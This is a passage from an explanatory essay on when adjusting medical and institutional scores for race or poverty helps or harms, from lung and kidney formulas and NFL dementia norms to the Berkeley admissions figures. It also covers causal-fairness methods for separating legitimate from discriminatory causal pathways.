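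A better test is to follow the people whom the new formula reclassifies. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* did this with 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. According to Epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025), a summary for doctors, the new formula moved 19.2% of the Black patients from normal to abnormal. Those patients' lungs later declined at about the same rate as those of Black patients whom both formulas called abnormal. Vyas, who led the study, and Levy take this as a sign that the old formula missed real disease. It probably did, at least among people whose doctors had already found a reason to test them, but the result is weaker evidence about the general population.

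A lower score can harm a patient as well as help. A Black firefighter could lose a job because of it. Vyas and Levy also cite research by Bonner and colleagues, which suggested that surgeons may be less willing to remove lung cancers from Black patients when race-neutral scores make their lungs look weaker. Some of those patients would miss an operation that could cure them, and others would avoid one that their lungs could not withstand.

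The VA suspended its switch over these two concerns, surgery and disability payments, and asked for more evidence. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of VA laboratories had already switched. The paper's survey, from early 2024, covered 66 lung specialists, nearly all at academic centres. Just over half said their laboratory used a race-neutral formula, and 64% recommended one. A quarter named misclassified disease as the main drawback. Only half could say correctly how both kinds of formula would score matched Black and white patients.

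Vyas and Levy, who belong to a thoracic society group that works on this change, call the shift in disability payments "an overdue recalibration". They concede that there is no gold standard for lung function to show which equation is correct. That uncertainty applies equally to the race-specific formula, so a health system that waits for proof still relies on an unproven norm. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, reports that a proposal to change the American Medical Association's guides to rating impairment succeeded. The guides had taken race into account in lung tests, and their ratings often determine workers' compensation.

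### Kidney estimates and lost waiting time

For kidneys there is something to check a formula against. Doctors can measure directly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, but it is slow, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The older equations then multiplied the estimate for Black patients:

estimate for a Black patient = 1.16 to 1.21 × estimate for anyone else with the same blood test, age and sex

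HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* traces the multiplier to studies in the 1990s in which Black participants had more creatinine in their blood. Researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, so the multiplier was meant to correct a measurement, while the lung formula changed the standard for a healthy result. The multiplier still affected patients in a similar way, because doctors compared the corrected number with a fixed threshold.

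In the United States, a kidney function estimate of 20 or below lets a patient start collecting waiting time for a transplant before needing dialysis. A patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 scores 20.9 with a race multiplier of 1.16, and does not qualify until the unadjusted estimate falls to 17.2. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner when the estimate left out race (*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, 2021). The common formulas also matched directly measured kidney function poorly.

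Specialists released an equation without race in September 2021. The transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time Black candidates had lost. Hospitals have to look for old test results that show when a candidate would have qualified without the multiplier (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

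HealthDay, citing a study of 181,314 people by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the policy led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Other candidates' chances of a transplant did not fall, but Khazanchi told STAT News that this may be because more kidneys became available (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

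The gain may be a one-off. Transplant rates have since flattened, and Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy addressed "a historical debt" which "has now been restored". One would expect this pattern after correcting people's places on the waiting list, but the correction doesn't help people who never get on the list.

The remedy also missed some eligible patients. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covered 274 Black patients who were eligible for extra time at one hospital. For 104 of them (38%), staff could not find the required laboratory results, and only 109 received any time. Patients with regular access to a doctor are more likely to have old blood tests on file, so the remedy tends to favour them over people who discovered their illness late.

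Hospitals have to record race to repair the damage, because only candidates registered as Black can claim the lost waiting time. This is in tension with the current government's approach. The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, quotes a Medicare rule, due to take effect on July 1, 2026, that transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The rule governs a payment programme and does not change the kidney equation. The United Network for Organ Sharing is trying to get out of a proposed class action over the delays, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. It argues that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the estimates.

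### The concussion settlement

Race-based norms helped determine which American football players received money for brain damage. Under a settlement that took effect in 2017, the National Football League compensates retired players who develop dementia. Clinicians diagnose it partly by comparing a player's scores on memory and thinking tests with the average for similar people. Many clinicians used norms that assumed a lower average for Black men.

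Suppose the average score is 50 in the norms for white men and 45 in the norms for Black men, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A player who scores 32 is 1.8 standard deviations below the white average but only 1.3 below the Black average. If the cut-off for an award is 1.5 standard deviations below average, he qualifies only if he is white.

Neuropsychologists made such norms because Black Americans' lower average scores partly reflect worse schooling, so a single norm would lead clinicians to diagnose dementia in some healthy Black people. But the settlement was supposed to compensate players for their decline from their own earlier level. Without a test from before a player's career, clinicians have to guess that level from the norm. Suppose a Black player started at 50 and fell to 32, a loss of 18 points. Using the race-based norm, clinicians would assume he started at 45 and estimate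 a loss of only 13. The common norm can produce the opposite error, since a Black player who fell from 45 to 36 lost 9 points but would be assumed to have started at 50 and lost 14.

Either norm produces errors for some people. The race-based norm's errors fall on Black men with real injuries and save money for the league responsible for compensating them. Retired players Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport sued in 2020, and in 2022 a federal judge approved an agreement to stop using race in the scoring and to rescore past tests.

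### When leaving race out does harm

A cancer forecast can go wrong in the opposite way. Having relatives with bowel cancer raises a patient's risk, but some patients don't know their family history and others are never asked. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this in 77,836 adults from the American South, 69% of them Black. Black participants reported a family history less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they didn't know, although more of them went on to develop bowel cancer.

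A reported family history raised the odds of bowel cancer within ten years by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably because many Black participants who reported no family history actually had one. A formula that ignores race lowers the predicted risk in the same way for everyone who reports no family history, so it underestimates Black people's risk.

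Zink and colleagues built one risk score without race and another in which race could change both the overall risk and the weight of family history. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk when the score included race, but only 66.1% when it did not, which was less than their share of the whole sample. If doctors used predicted risk to decide whom to screen, they would screen fewer Black patients with the score that left out race.

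The evidence for unreliable family histories is indirect, since the researchers relied on what participants said about their relatives. But the pattern held when they controlled for education, income and insurance. As with the lung formulas, overall accuracy hardly changed. The chance of ranking a Black participant who developed cancer above one who didn't rose only from 60.8% to 61.1%.

Leaving race out of a medical score can do little harm, as in diabetes screening. At the same age and weight, Asian Americans are more likely than white Americans to have diabetes, so a score without race underestimates their risk. But *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found that including race added little practical benefit. Most people got the same screening advice either way. Those whose advice changed were near the point where the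 benefits of screening barely outweigh its drawbacks, so the wrong advice did them little harm.

### Why the same variable helps in one formula and harms in another

The lung formula sets a norm, while the cancer score makes a forecast. With Y as a person's health, X as the medical facts and Z as the racial group, the two measure need differently:

need, judged against a norm = E(Y | X, Z) − Y

need, forecast in advance = healthy level − E(Y | X, Z)

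Suppose injustice has lowered a group's average health by 10 points beyond what X explains. As with hospital scores, adding Z lowers the group's expected outcome. When the formula sets a norm to compare patients against, this makes a member's need look smaller, so a lung test that includes race can hide an injury. When the formula is used as a forecast, the member's need looks greater because the formula predicts worse health, so a cancer score that includes race can lead to earlier screening.

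This holds when a high estimate of need brings help. The effect reverses for some forecasts that are used to ration an option to people who are likely to do well. An older calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances of success. A doctor who trusted it might steer them towards another caesarean, even if earlier Black and Hispanic patients had worse outcomes because of the care they received. Specialists have since revised the calculator to leave out race.

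Before anyone adds race to a forecast, they need to know what doctors will do with the result and have some idea why race predicts the outcome. If race is predictive because records are poor, that is a reason to include it, at least until the records improve. If the gap in outcomes comes from poor treatment, doctors can use an accurate forecast to identify who needs more care, but it doesn't justify offering those patients less.

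### When the outcome carries the inequity

All of this assumes that Y measures the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness. The software did not use race as an input. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

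But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The software learned that pattern and gave Black patients lower scores. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* reports that Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for extra help. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

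No choice of covariates would have fixed this. Adding race would probably have made it worse, because the formula could then have predicted Black patients' lower spending more accurately. Changing the target to count illness as well as cost did help. Zink and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem, since doctors may miss cancers in patients they rarely see. They tried other definitions of a cancer case and got similar results.

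Hospital readmission rates have the same weakness. They don't count a poor patient who falls ill again but can't get back to hospital, so a hospital's rate can look good because its patients lack access to care.

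## Can causal pathways show which variables are admissible?

Poverty or race often predicts an outcome for several reasons, and adjusting for it removes the effects of all of them together. Researchers in causal fairness try to separate these reasons by mapping the pathways from group membership to the outcome, judging which are legitimate, and removing the effects of the others. A variable is admissible if people accept its influence on the score as legitimate, even though it carries differences between groups.

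### The Berkeley admissions figures

In 1973, about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, got in, compared with 35% of the 4,321 women. Each department chose its own students. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, gives the figures for the six largest:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
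|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Men had a much higher admission rate overall, but women had a higher rate in four of the six departments. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had spread their applications across the departments in the same way, and each department's admission rates for men and for women had stayed the same, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have been admitted.

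The figures suggest bias against women before adjustment for department and a slight bias against men afterward. Neither comparison settles whether the university was unfair. Judging by the raw gap blames admissions committees for applicants' choices of department. Adjusting for department assumes the university didn't influence those choices, but some departments may have discouraged women from applying by treating them badly. In that case the adjustment hides discrimination, as adjusting for the diploma would have in *Griggs*.

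Adjusting for every recorded variable doesn't solve the problem, because any added variable may also carry discrimination. It can even create a new error. If only exceptionally good women dared to apply to an unwelcoming department, equal admission rates there would mean the department held women to a higher standard.

People who disagree about Berkeley can agree on all the numbers. They disagree about two routes, and about whether the university is answerable for the longer one:

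- gender → admission
- gender → department choice → admission

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a strict test. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Write A for the group, X for the other facts on file and Ŷ for the prediction or decision. For every possible result y and every other group a′, the test requires

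P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Setting A to a′ also changes whatever depends on A. To calculate the result, analysts first use what they know about the person to infer background factors that group membership does not affect, such as talent. They then change the group and recalculate everything that depends on it, keeping the background factors fixed. A female applicant's male counterpart might therefore have applied to a different department.

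The simplest way to pass the test is to use only variables that group membership does not affect. But leaving out the group variable itself can make a prediction less fair, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose that

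liking for red cars = aggressiveness + 1 for members of that race

An insurer who sees only the car overcharges members of that race. An insurer who also knows the driver's race can subtract the 1 that race adds and recover aggressiveness, the trait that predicts accidents. Including race in the cancer score helped for a similar reason, because family history meant different things in different groups.

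Gender affects department choice at Berkeley, so counterfactual fairness would count the path from gender through department to admission as unfair, along with the direct path. Many people would find that too strict, because some departments have more applicants per place than others and an admissions committee can hardly ignore that.

### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) allow exceptions for "resolving" variables, which group membership affects in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from the group to the prediction passes through no resolving variable. When gender affects admission both directly and through department choice, the direct path counts as discrimination, and the path through department choice also counts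 unless department choice is resolving.

That definition suits a sceptic, who distrusts every route until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues define discrimination through proxies for people who would rather trust a route until they have a reason not to. A proxy here is a variable that group membership affects and that should not influence the prediction, such as a person's name. Under this definition, every route is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy.

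Leaving the proxy out of the model may not be enough. Suppose a postcode index P affects exam marks X because some areas have better schools:

X = 3P + everything else

A prediction based on X alone still rises by 3 for each unit of P. Kilbertus and colleagues would also give the model the postcode, weighted to cancel its influence, so the prediction uses X − 3P. Formally, they require that the prediction would not change if someone moved a person to another postcode and let the exam mark adjust.

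They also proved that naming the resolving variables does not solve the problem in the earlier loan example, where the data alone were not enough to distinguish two scenarios. Without a causal diagram, the data are still not always enough to determine whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination. Labelling a variable as resolving is a value judgement, and who may make it is a question for ethics and law.

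The label is also crude because it applies to a whole variable. Applicants may choose a department partly out of interest and partly because another department was hostile. To keep one influence and remove the other, analysts have to judge each causal pathway separately.

### Direct and indirect effects in numbers

To measure a single route, analysts use a nested counterfactual, written Y(a, M(a′)). Here Y is the outcome and M a mediator such as department choice. The expression stands for the outcome if a person's group were a when the decision was made, but the mediator took the value it would have had in group a′. Comparing group 1 with group 0 gives

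direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The two add up to the total effect, because the middle term cancels.

Suppose A is 1 for women and 0 for men, M is how competitive the chosen department is, and Y is the percentage chance of admission. The coefficients below are invented to reproduce Berkeley's overall rates:

M = 4 + 2A + individual variation

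Y = 64 + A − 5M + individual variation

On average, men apply to departments at level 4 and have a 44% chance (64 − 20). Women apply at level 6 and have a 35% chance (64 + 1 − 30). Women who applied as men do would have a 45% chance (64 + 1 − 20). Being a woman therefore has a direct effect of +1 point and an indirect effect of −10, for a total of −9.

In a linear model, a shortcut is to multiply the coefficients along each route. Gender raises M by 2 and each unit of M lowers the chance by 5, which gives −10. This product measures how much of the gap runs through department choice, but it doesn't explain why women chose the departments they did.

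### Removing one route from a model

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, build the judgement about routes into the fitting of a model. They look for the parameters that best fit the data, subject to

lower limit ≤ estimated effect along the unfair routes ≤ upper limit

A reward model is also fitted to data, so in principle its developers could constrain it in the same way.

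Nabi and Shpitser give the example of hiring for a construction job, where gender can affect the decision directly, through the number of children an applicant has, or through a strength test. They treat the first two routes as unfair and the third as legitimate. The same test would be unfair for an accounting job, so whether a variable is admissible depends on what the decision is for as well as on the causal diagram.

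A new applicant's data come from the unfair world, so the constrained model cannot use them unchanged. Nabi and Shpitser average over the variables that the constraint involves. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that averaging discards legitimate information about the individual. They instead correct each variable by subtracting only the influence that reached it along unfair pathways.

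Suppose a university decides that both routes from gender to admission are unfair and wants a prediction for a woman who applied to a department at level 7. The ordinary prediction is 30% (64 + 1 − 35). Chiappa and Gillam's method subtracts the 2 levels that gender added to her choice, leaving 5, and drops the direct effect of 1 point. The corrected prediction is 39% (64 − 25). It still reflects that she aimed higher than most women, whereas averaging over department choice would give every applicant the same prediction.

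*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by the team that proposed counterfactual fairness, adapts that test to distinguish between causal pathways. It uses a diagram like Berkeley's, in which group membership is allowed to influence the prediction through one variable but not through another. The method extracts the part of each observed variable that is known to be fair and bases the prediction on those parts.

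### Two routes from poverty to readmission

Hospital readmissions can be treated in the same way. Unstable housing and worse discharge care can both send poor patients back, but the hospital is responsible only for the care:

- poverty → unstable housing → readmission
- poverty → worse discharge care → readmission

Let H be 1 if a patient has unstable housing and 0 otherwise. Let D be the number of discharge steps that staff leave out, such as explaining the medicines or booking a follow-up appointment. With invented figures, the percentage chance of readmission is

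Y = 15 + 20H + 3D

| | Other patients | Poor patients | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable housing | 10% | 30% | 4 points |
| Discharge steps left out, on average | 1 | 3 | 6 points |
| Readmitted | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

An ordinary adjustment for poverty makes 30% the expected rate for poor patients. That removes all 10 points, including the 6 that come from worse care. To allow for housing alone, we need the rate that poor patients would have with their own housing but with the discharge care that other patients get:

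E[Y(H(1), D(0))] = 15 + 20 × 0.3 + 3 × 1 = 24

Against a baseline of 24%, hospitals have 6 excess readmissions per hundred poor patients. In the earlier example, where every hospital shared the same failing, half of hospital A's patients and a tenth of hospital B's were poor, and both hospitals scored zero after adjustment for poverty. With the new baseline, A's readmission rate is 25% against an expected 22%, and B's is 21% against 20.4%. Both now have a reason to improve. But A's excess is larger only because a larger share of its patients are poor, so a penalty based on these figures would still fall hardest on the safety-net hospital.

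The 24% baseline still assumes that staff leave out one step, as they do for other patients. Comparing the two groups cannot reveal this failing, because it affects both equally. A norm could instead require staff to leave out no steps, which would lower the expected rate to 21% for poor patients and 17% for others.

Here the averaging that Chiappa and Gillam criticise is the right choice, because discharge care is part of what the regulator is judging.

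To calculate the 24% from real records, analysts would need each patient's housing situation before admission, because a neighbourhood average would hide differences between patients. They should include poverty in the model when they estimate the effect of housing, then leave poverty's coefficient out when they calculate the expected rate. If they never include poverty, the estimated effect of housing will include some of the effect of bad care, because patients with unstable housing are more often poor. With 30% of patients poor, the estimated effect of unstable housing would be 21.9 points instead of 20, and the adjusted gap would be 5.6 points instead of 6, a small error compared with losing all 6.

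Records of discharge care are harder to do without. With only poverty and housing in the data, analysts would find 6 unexplained points but could not tell whether hurried discharges or patients' inability to pay for medicines caused them. They would need to know what staff did for each patient, preferably from a more reliable record than a ticked box. They would also need data on some poor patients who received full care and some patients who were not poor but did not receive it. Otherwise, the model's estimates for those combinations would rest on assumptions.

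### When the data cannot separate the routes

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) directly, because no woman applies to Berkeley both as a woman and as a man. Analysts infer it by assuming, among other things, that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. If one does, the effect may be non-identifiable, which means that different values of the effect fit the data equally well, even after collecting more records of the same kind.

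Suppose addiction is equally common among poor and other patients, and that it leads to both unstable housing and readmission. Analysts who do not measure addiction may estimate the effect of housing at 35 points instead of 20. The allowance for housing then rises from 4 points to 7, and the part attributed to the hospital falls from 6 to 3. The analysts could not tell from the records that they had mistaken half the effect of bad care for an effect of housing.

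Nabi and Shpitser suggest trying to measure the missing factor or find a good proxy for it. They also suggest calculating a range of possible values for the effect, though statisticians have worked out such ranges only for some diagrams, or limiting the combined effect of a larger set of pathways when the data identify that combined effect. Limiting the combined effect works only if all the pathways affect the outcome in the same direction. In the Berkeley example, the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −10, so the total of −9 understates the indirect effect, and limiting the total would not properly limit the indirect effect.

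Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the diagram until the effect can be calculated, which they call "redefining success". They would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a correction that leaves discrimination in place. That is sensible advice for a new scoring rule, but a regulator already running a penalty programme has to use some rule in the meantime. Even using the unadjusted rate means assuming that none of the gap comes from patients' circumstances.

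Some routes are hard to separate even with complete records. Suppose hospitals also discharge homeless patients early, so that housing affects discharge care. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which develops Nabi and Shpitser's approach, gives formulas for two linked mediators such as housing and discharge care. One formula isolates the route that runs directly from poverty to discharge care, and another covers all the routes through housing, including housing's effect on care.

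A regulator would want to split that second effect, allowing for the hardship of having no home but not for the way hospitals treat people who have none. The calculation would then have to assign the same patient poor housing when estimating hardship and better housing when estimating how staff treat them. The coefficients of a linear model still give an answer, but the records do not determine one without such an assumption about the model's form.

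### Can race be a cause?

A government could make someone less poor by giving them money or a flat, but it is much harder to picture what changing someone's race would involve. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) cite the statisticians' slogan "no causation without manipulation" and note that anyone who treats race as a cause must specify what changing it would mean.

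One response is to study perceived race. Researchers can send employers identical applications under different names to see how employers react to the race they perceive. These experiments provide good evidence about the direct path from race to a decision, but little about longer paths, such as the effect of segregated schooling on the qualifications listed in the application. Kilbertus and colleagues take a similar approach by asking what would happen if a proxy changed, instead of race itself.

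Critics think path-specific methods still have this problem. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) objects that they still treat race as something "toggled white or black" at the top of the diagram, however carefully the analyst sorts the paths below. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that before applying counterfactual fairness, we must choose which imaginary worlds to consider and decide what makes one close to ours.

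*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) illustrates how much this demands in practice with the example of a Black high school student who has a grade average of 3.7, applies for something and hears nothing back. To judge whether that was fair, we want to know what would have happened to the student's white counterpart. If race lowered the student's grades unfairly, we should compare the student with a white student whose average is above 3.7. How far above depends on how race affects grades and which of those effects are unfair, and the method assumes we already know both.

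These objections are strongest when race stands for a whole life history. They matter less for the discharge example, where the variables are a place to live and what staff did or did not do. If Black patients leave hospital with fewer explanations than white patients, the hospital can correct that without imagining the same person with a different race.

### Fair policies that every decision-maker would reject

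Nilforoshan and colleagues also raise a practical objection. They consider a college with a fixed number of places and a set of decision-makers who all want students to graduate but differ in how much they value diversity. Each values admitting an applicant at

chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant belongs to an under-represented group

where λ is zero or more and varies from one decision-maker to another. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the researchers found the best policy that satisfied each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, some other policy would have produced more graduates and a more diverse class, so all the decision-makers would have preferred it. They then proved that this happens for almost every possible population under most of the definitions, including path-specific fairness.

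In the college example, path-specific fairness even requires admission by lottery. Suppose the college forbids the route from race through educational opportunity to test scores. Each applicant's chance of admission must then equal the average chance they would have with the scores they might have got as a member of the other group. The applicant with the highest chance might have got any score as a member of the other group, so the average covers everyone in that group. It can equal the highest chance only if everyone in that group has that chance. By the same reasoning, everyone in the first group must have it too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, it could select by age but still not by test score.

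The lottery result depends on comparing people who match on every observed covariate, and on race affecting different people's scores by different amounts. If race lowered every score in one group by exactly 5 points, the college could satisfy the definition by lowering that group's cut-off by 5 points. The result does not apply to Nabi and Shpitser's version, which compares people less narrowly. Still, all the decision-makers would usually consider policies that satisfy that version worse.

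The theorem compares policies by the preferences of decision-makers who care about graduation and diversity, so it does not prove that every racial group ends up worse off. Someone who also cares about how the college treats each applicant might still choose the fair policy. The researchers prove a similar result for equalized odds, a common statistical criterion that requires equal error rates across groups, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

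The theorem does not apply directly to a hospital score, because a score doesn't share out a fixed number of places. It is still a good reason to work out what a rule would do before adopting it. A score could remove exactly the right causal pathways and still take money from the hospitals that poor patients depend on.

### What each route costs in accuracy

Removing a causal pathway usually makes a model worse at predicting the recorded outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) note in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* that some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a reason for using a variable that tracks a protected group.

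Nabi and Shpitser measured the loss of accuracy in two datasets. In records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they treated the direct effect of race as unfair and its effect through prior convictions as fair. In their unconstrained model, the odds of reoffending were 1.3 times as high for a Black defendant as for the same defendant if white. Keeping that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%.

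Accuracy fell much more in a dataset on American incomes, where they removed both the direct effect of gender and its effect through marital status. The model's accuracy at predicting who earned more than $50,000 fell from 82% to 72%. Leaving out gender didn't reduce accuracy, but it also failed to remove the discrimination as they had defined it. Some of the ten-point drop is probably due more to their method than to the constraint. The constrained model averages over education, occupation and working hours as well as marital status, so it loses the individual information that Chiappa and Gillam try to keep.

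Plečko and Bareinboim divide the total increase in prediction error among the routes. They remove one route at a time and record how much the error grows and how much the predicted gap between groups changes. Dividing the change in the gap by the added error shows how much fairness removing each route gains for a given loss of accuracy.

To try the method on the invented Berkeley model, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, the competitiveness of chosen departments has a variance of 1 within each gender, and each model may reset its overall average. Removing the direct effect adds only 0.25 to the mean squared error. It also widens the predicted gap from 9 points to 10, because the direct effect favoured women. Removing the indirect effect as well adds another 45 to the error and closes the gap.

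The change in error from removing each effect depends on the order of removal. If we remove the indirect effect first, the error rises by 50, and removing the direct effect then lowers it by 4.75, because the direct effect had been pushing predictions the wrong way. To avoid depending on one order, Plečko and Bareinboim average the change in error for each route over all orders.

The loss also depends on how the analyst removes the route. In Plečko and Bareinboim's linear example, the model that removes the indirect effect ignores the mediator completely, and the figure of 45 is based on the same approach. Chiappa and Gillam's correction would keep the difference between each applicant and what is usual for their gender, which would reduce the loss from 45 to 20.

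Plečko and Bareinboim applied their method to 2018 US census data, imagining a government that uses a model to set salaries for new employees. Removing the effect of gender through family status, education and type of work reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect reduced accuracy less and narrowed the gender gap most for each unit of accuracy lost. They conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict when analysed by causal pathway, although other researchers have found the trade-off negligible in practice. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also analyses the trade-off causally, and addresses it by changing the data before training.

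All these figures measure accuracy against actual outcomes. If employers underpaid women in 2018, a model that stops reproducing the underpayment will look less accurate. That is a real loss when forecasting salaries, but when the model is used to set them, as in the census example, part of the measured error is the extra pay that underpaid women should have received.

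## Who decides which differences are legitimate?

A causal diagram can help show how much of a gap is due to housing and how much to discharge care, but not whether either one excuses the hospital. Whoever adjusts the score has to decide that for every cause of the gap, and remove only the effects of the causes they count as excuses.

*Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives an example in which people's health varies with sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. An analyst might call the differences by sex fair and those by ethnicity and deprivation unfair. Each of the three could be judged fair or unfair, so there are eight possible verdicts (ten variables would give 1,024), and the data fit all eight equally well.

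Health insurance regulators have made such choices since the 1990s. In Belgium, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland, insurers compete but may not charge people more for being ill, so regulators compensate insurers whose members are likely to need expensive care. *Acceptable costs and risk adjustment* (Schokkaert, Beck and colleagues, 2006) describes how the five countries made different choices about what to compensate. Costs vary between regions, for example, because people in some places are sicker, prefer more treatment or have doctors who provide too much of it. Belgium compensated insurers for members in urban areas and poor housing but not for a plentiful supply of medical services, apparently to give insurers a reason to resist unnecessary treatment. Switzerland did not compensate for region and let insurers charge more in expensive regions. Schokkaert and colleagues write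 that deciding which variables to compensate for "is not a scientific problem" but an ethical and political one.

Someone also has to classify the variation a model cannot explain, a problem *Unexplained health inequality* examines. Some researchers attribute it to luck and others to effort. In an adjusted hospital score, it is attributed to the hospital.

### What people are responsible for

One way to divide the causes is by whether people are responsible for them. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, separates a person's effort from their circumstances, the things society does not hold them responsible for. People with the same circumstances form a "type". Opportunities are equal when people who try equally hard do equally well, whatever their type.

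Effort is hard to compare because circumstances affect it. Children at badly funded schools may give up earlier than they would elsewhere. Roemer therefore ranks each person's effort only against that of others of the same type. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. By Roemer's measure, a disadvantaged person at 1.25 has tried as hard as an advantaged person at 2, and should do as well.

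Like scoring group B against its own mean, this ranking compares people only with their own group, but it counts more of the gap as unfair rather than less. This is because Roemer lowers the effort expected of disadvantaged people without lowering the outcome they should reach.

The method still tends to understate unfairness, because it attributes to effort whatever the recorded circumstances do not explain. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2023) adds that ranking within types makes sense only if we have a causal theory of why some circumstances make effort harder. Roemer also argues that children below an age of consent, perhaps 16, are not responsible for their actions, so everything they have done by then counts as circumstance. English pupils sit the Progress 8 exams at about that age, so on this view they are not responsible for any of the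 gap between poor and better-off pupils, though that does not mean their schools caused it.

Not everyone divides responsibility this way. Roemer and Trannoy, in *Inequality of Opportunity*, contrast the view that people are responsible for their preferences, which they attribute to Ronald Dworkin and Marc Fleurbaey, with the view that people are responsible only for what they control. David Jenkins objects that Roemer's model compares the effort of people in radically unequal circumstances as if this were unproblematic. It is hard to say what a homeless person and a rich person have in common if each ranks 60th of 100 for effort within their own group. But comparing their raw effort would be worse, because it would ignore their circumstances.

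### What the evaluated party can change

A regulator scoring a hospital is judging the hospital, not its patients, so by the control criterion it should adjust for whatever the hospital cannot change. Fiscella, Burstin and Nerenz used this criterion to contrast blood-sugar control with central-line infections.

What counts as changeable depends on who is supposed to change it. *A three-stage approach to measuring health inequalities and inequities* (Asada, Hurley and colleagues, 2014) compares two definitions of an unfair difference in health. Under the first, a difference is unfair if its cause is beyond the individual's control, and under the second, if government policy could change it. The researchers classify smoking, weight and exercise as fair causes under the first definition and unfair under the second.

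In a survey of 3,057 Canadians, the two definitions gave almost the same amount of unfair inequality. The model explained only about 20% of the variation in health, so reclassifying a few variables could not change the total much. The choice of definition would matter more for a score in which the disputed variable predicts the outcome well.

### Need, preference and business necessity

Researchers studying gaps in care often start from a definition that the US Institute of Medicine published in 2003. According to *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, it defines a disparity as a difference in the quality of care for racial or ethnic minorities that is not due to factors such as their health or clinical needs. Zhang and Coyte (2020) explain in *Inequality of opportunity in healthcare expenditures* that the Institute also accepts patients' preferences as a legitimate reason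 for differences. If Black patients have fewer knee operations, the gap is a disparity when surgeons offer them the operation less often, but not when fewer of them have arthritis or want surgery.

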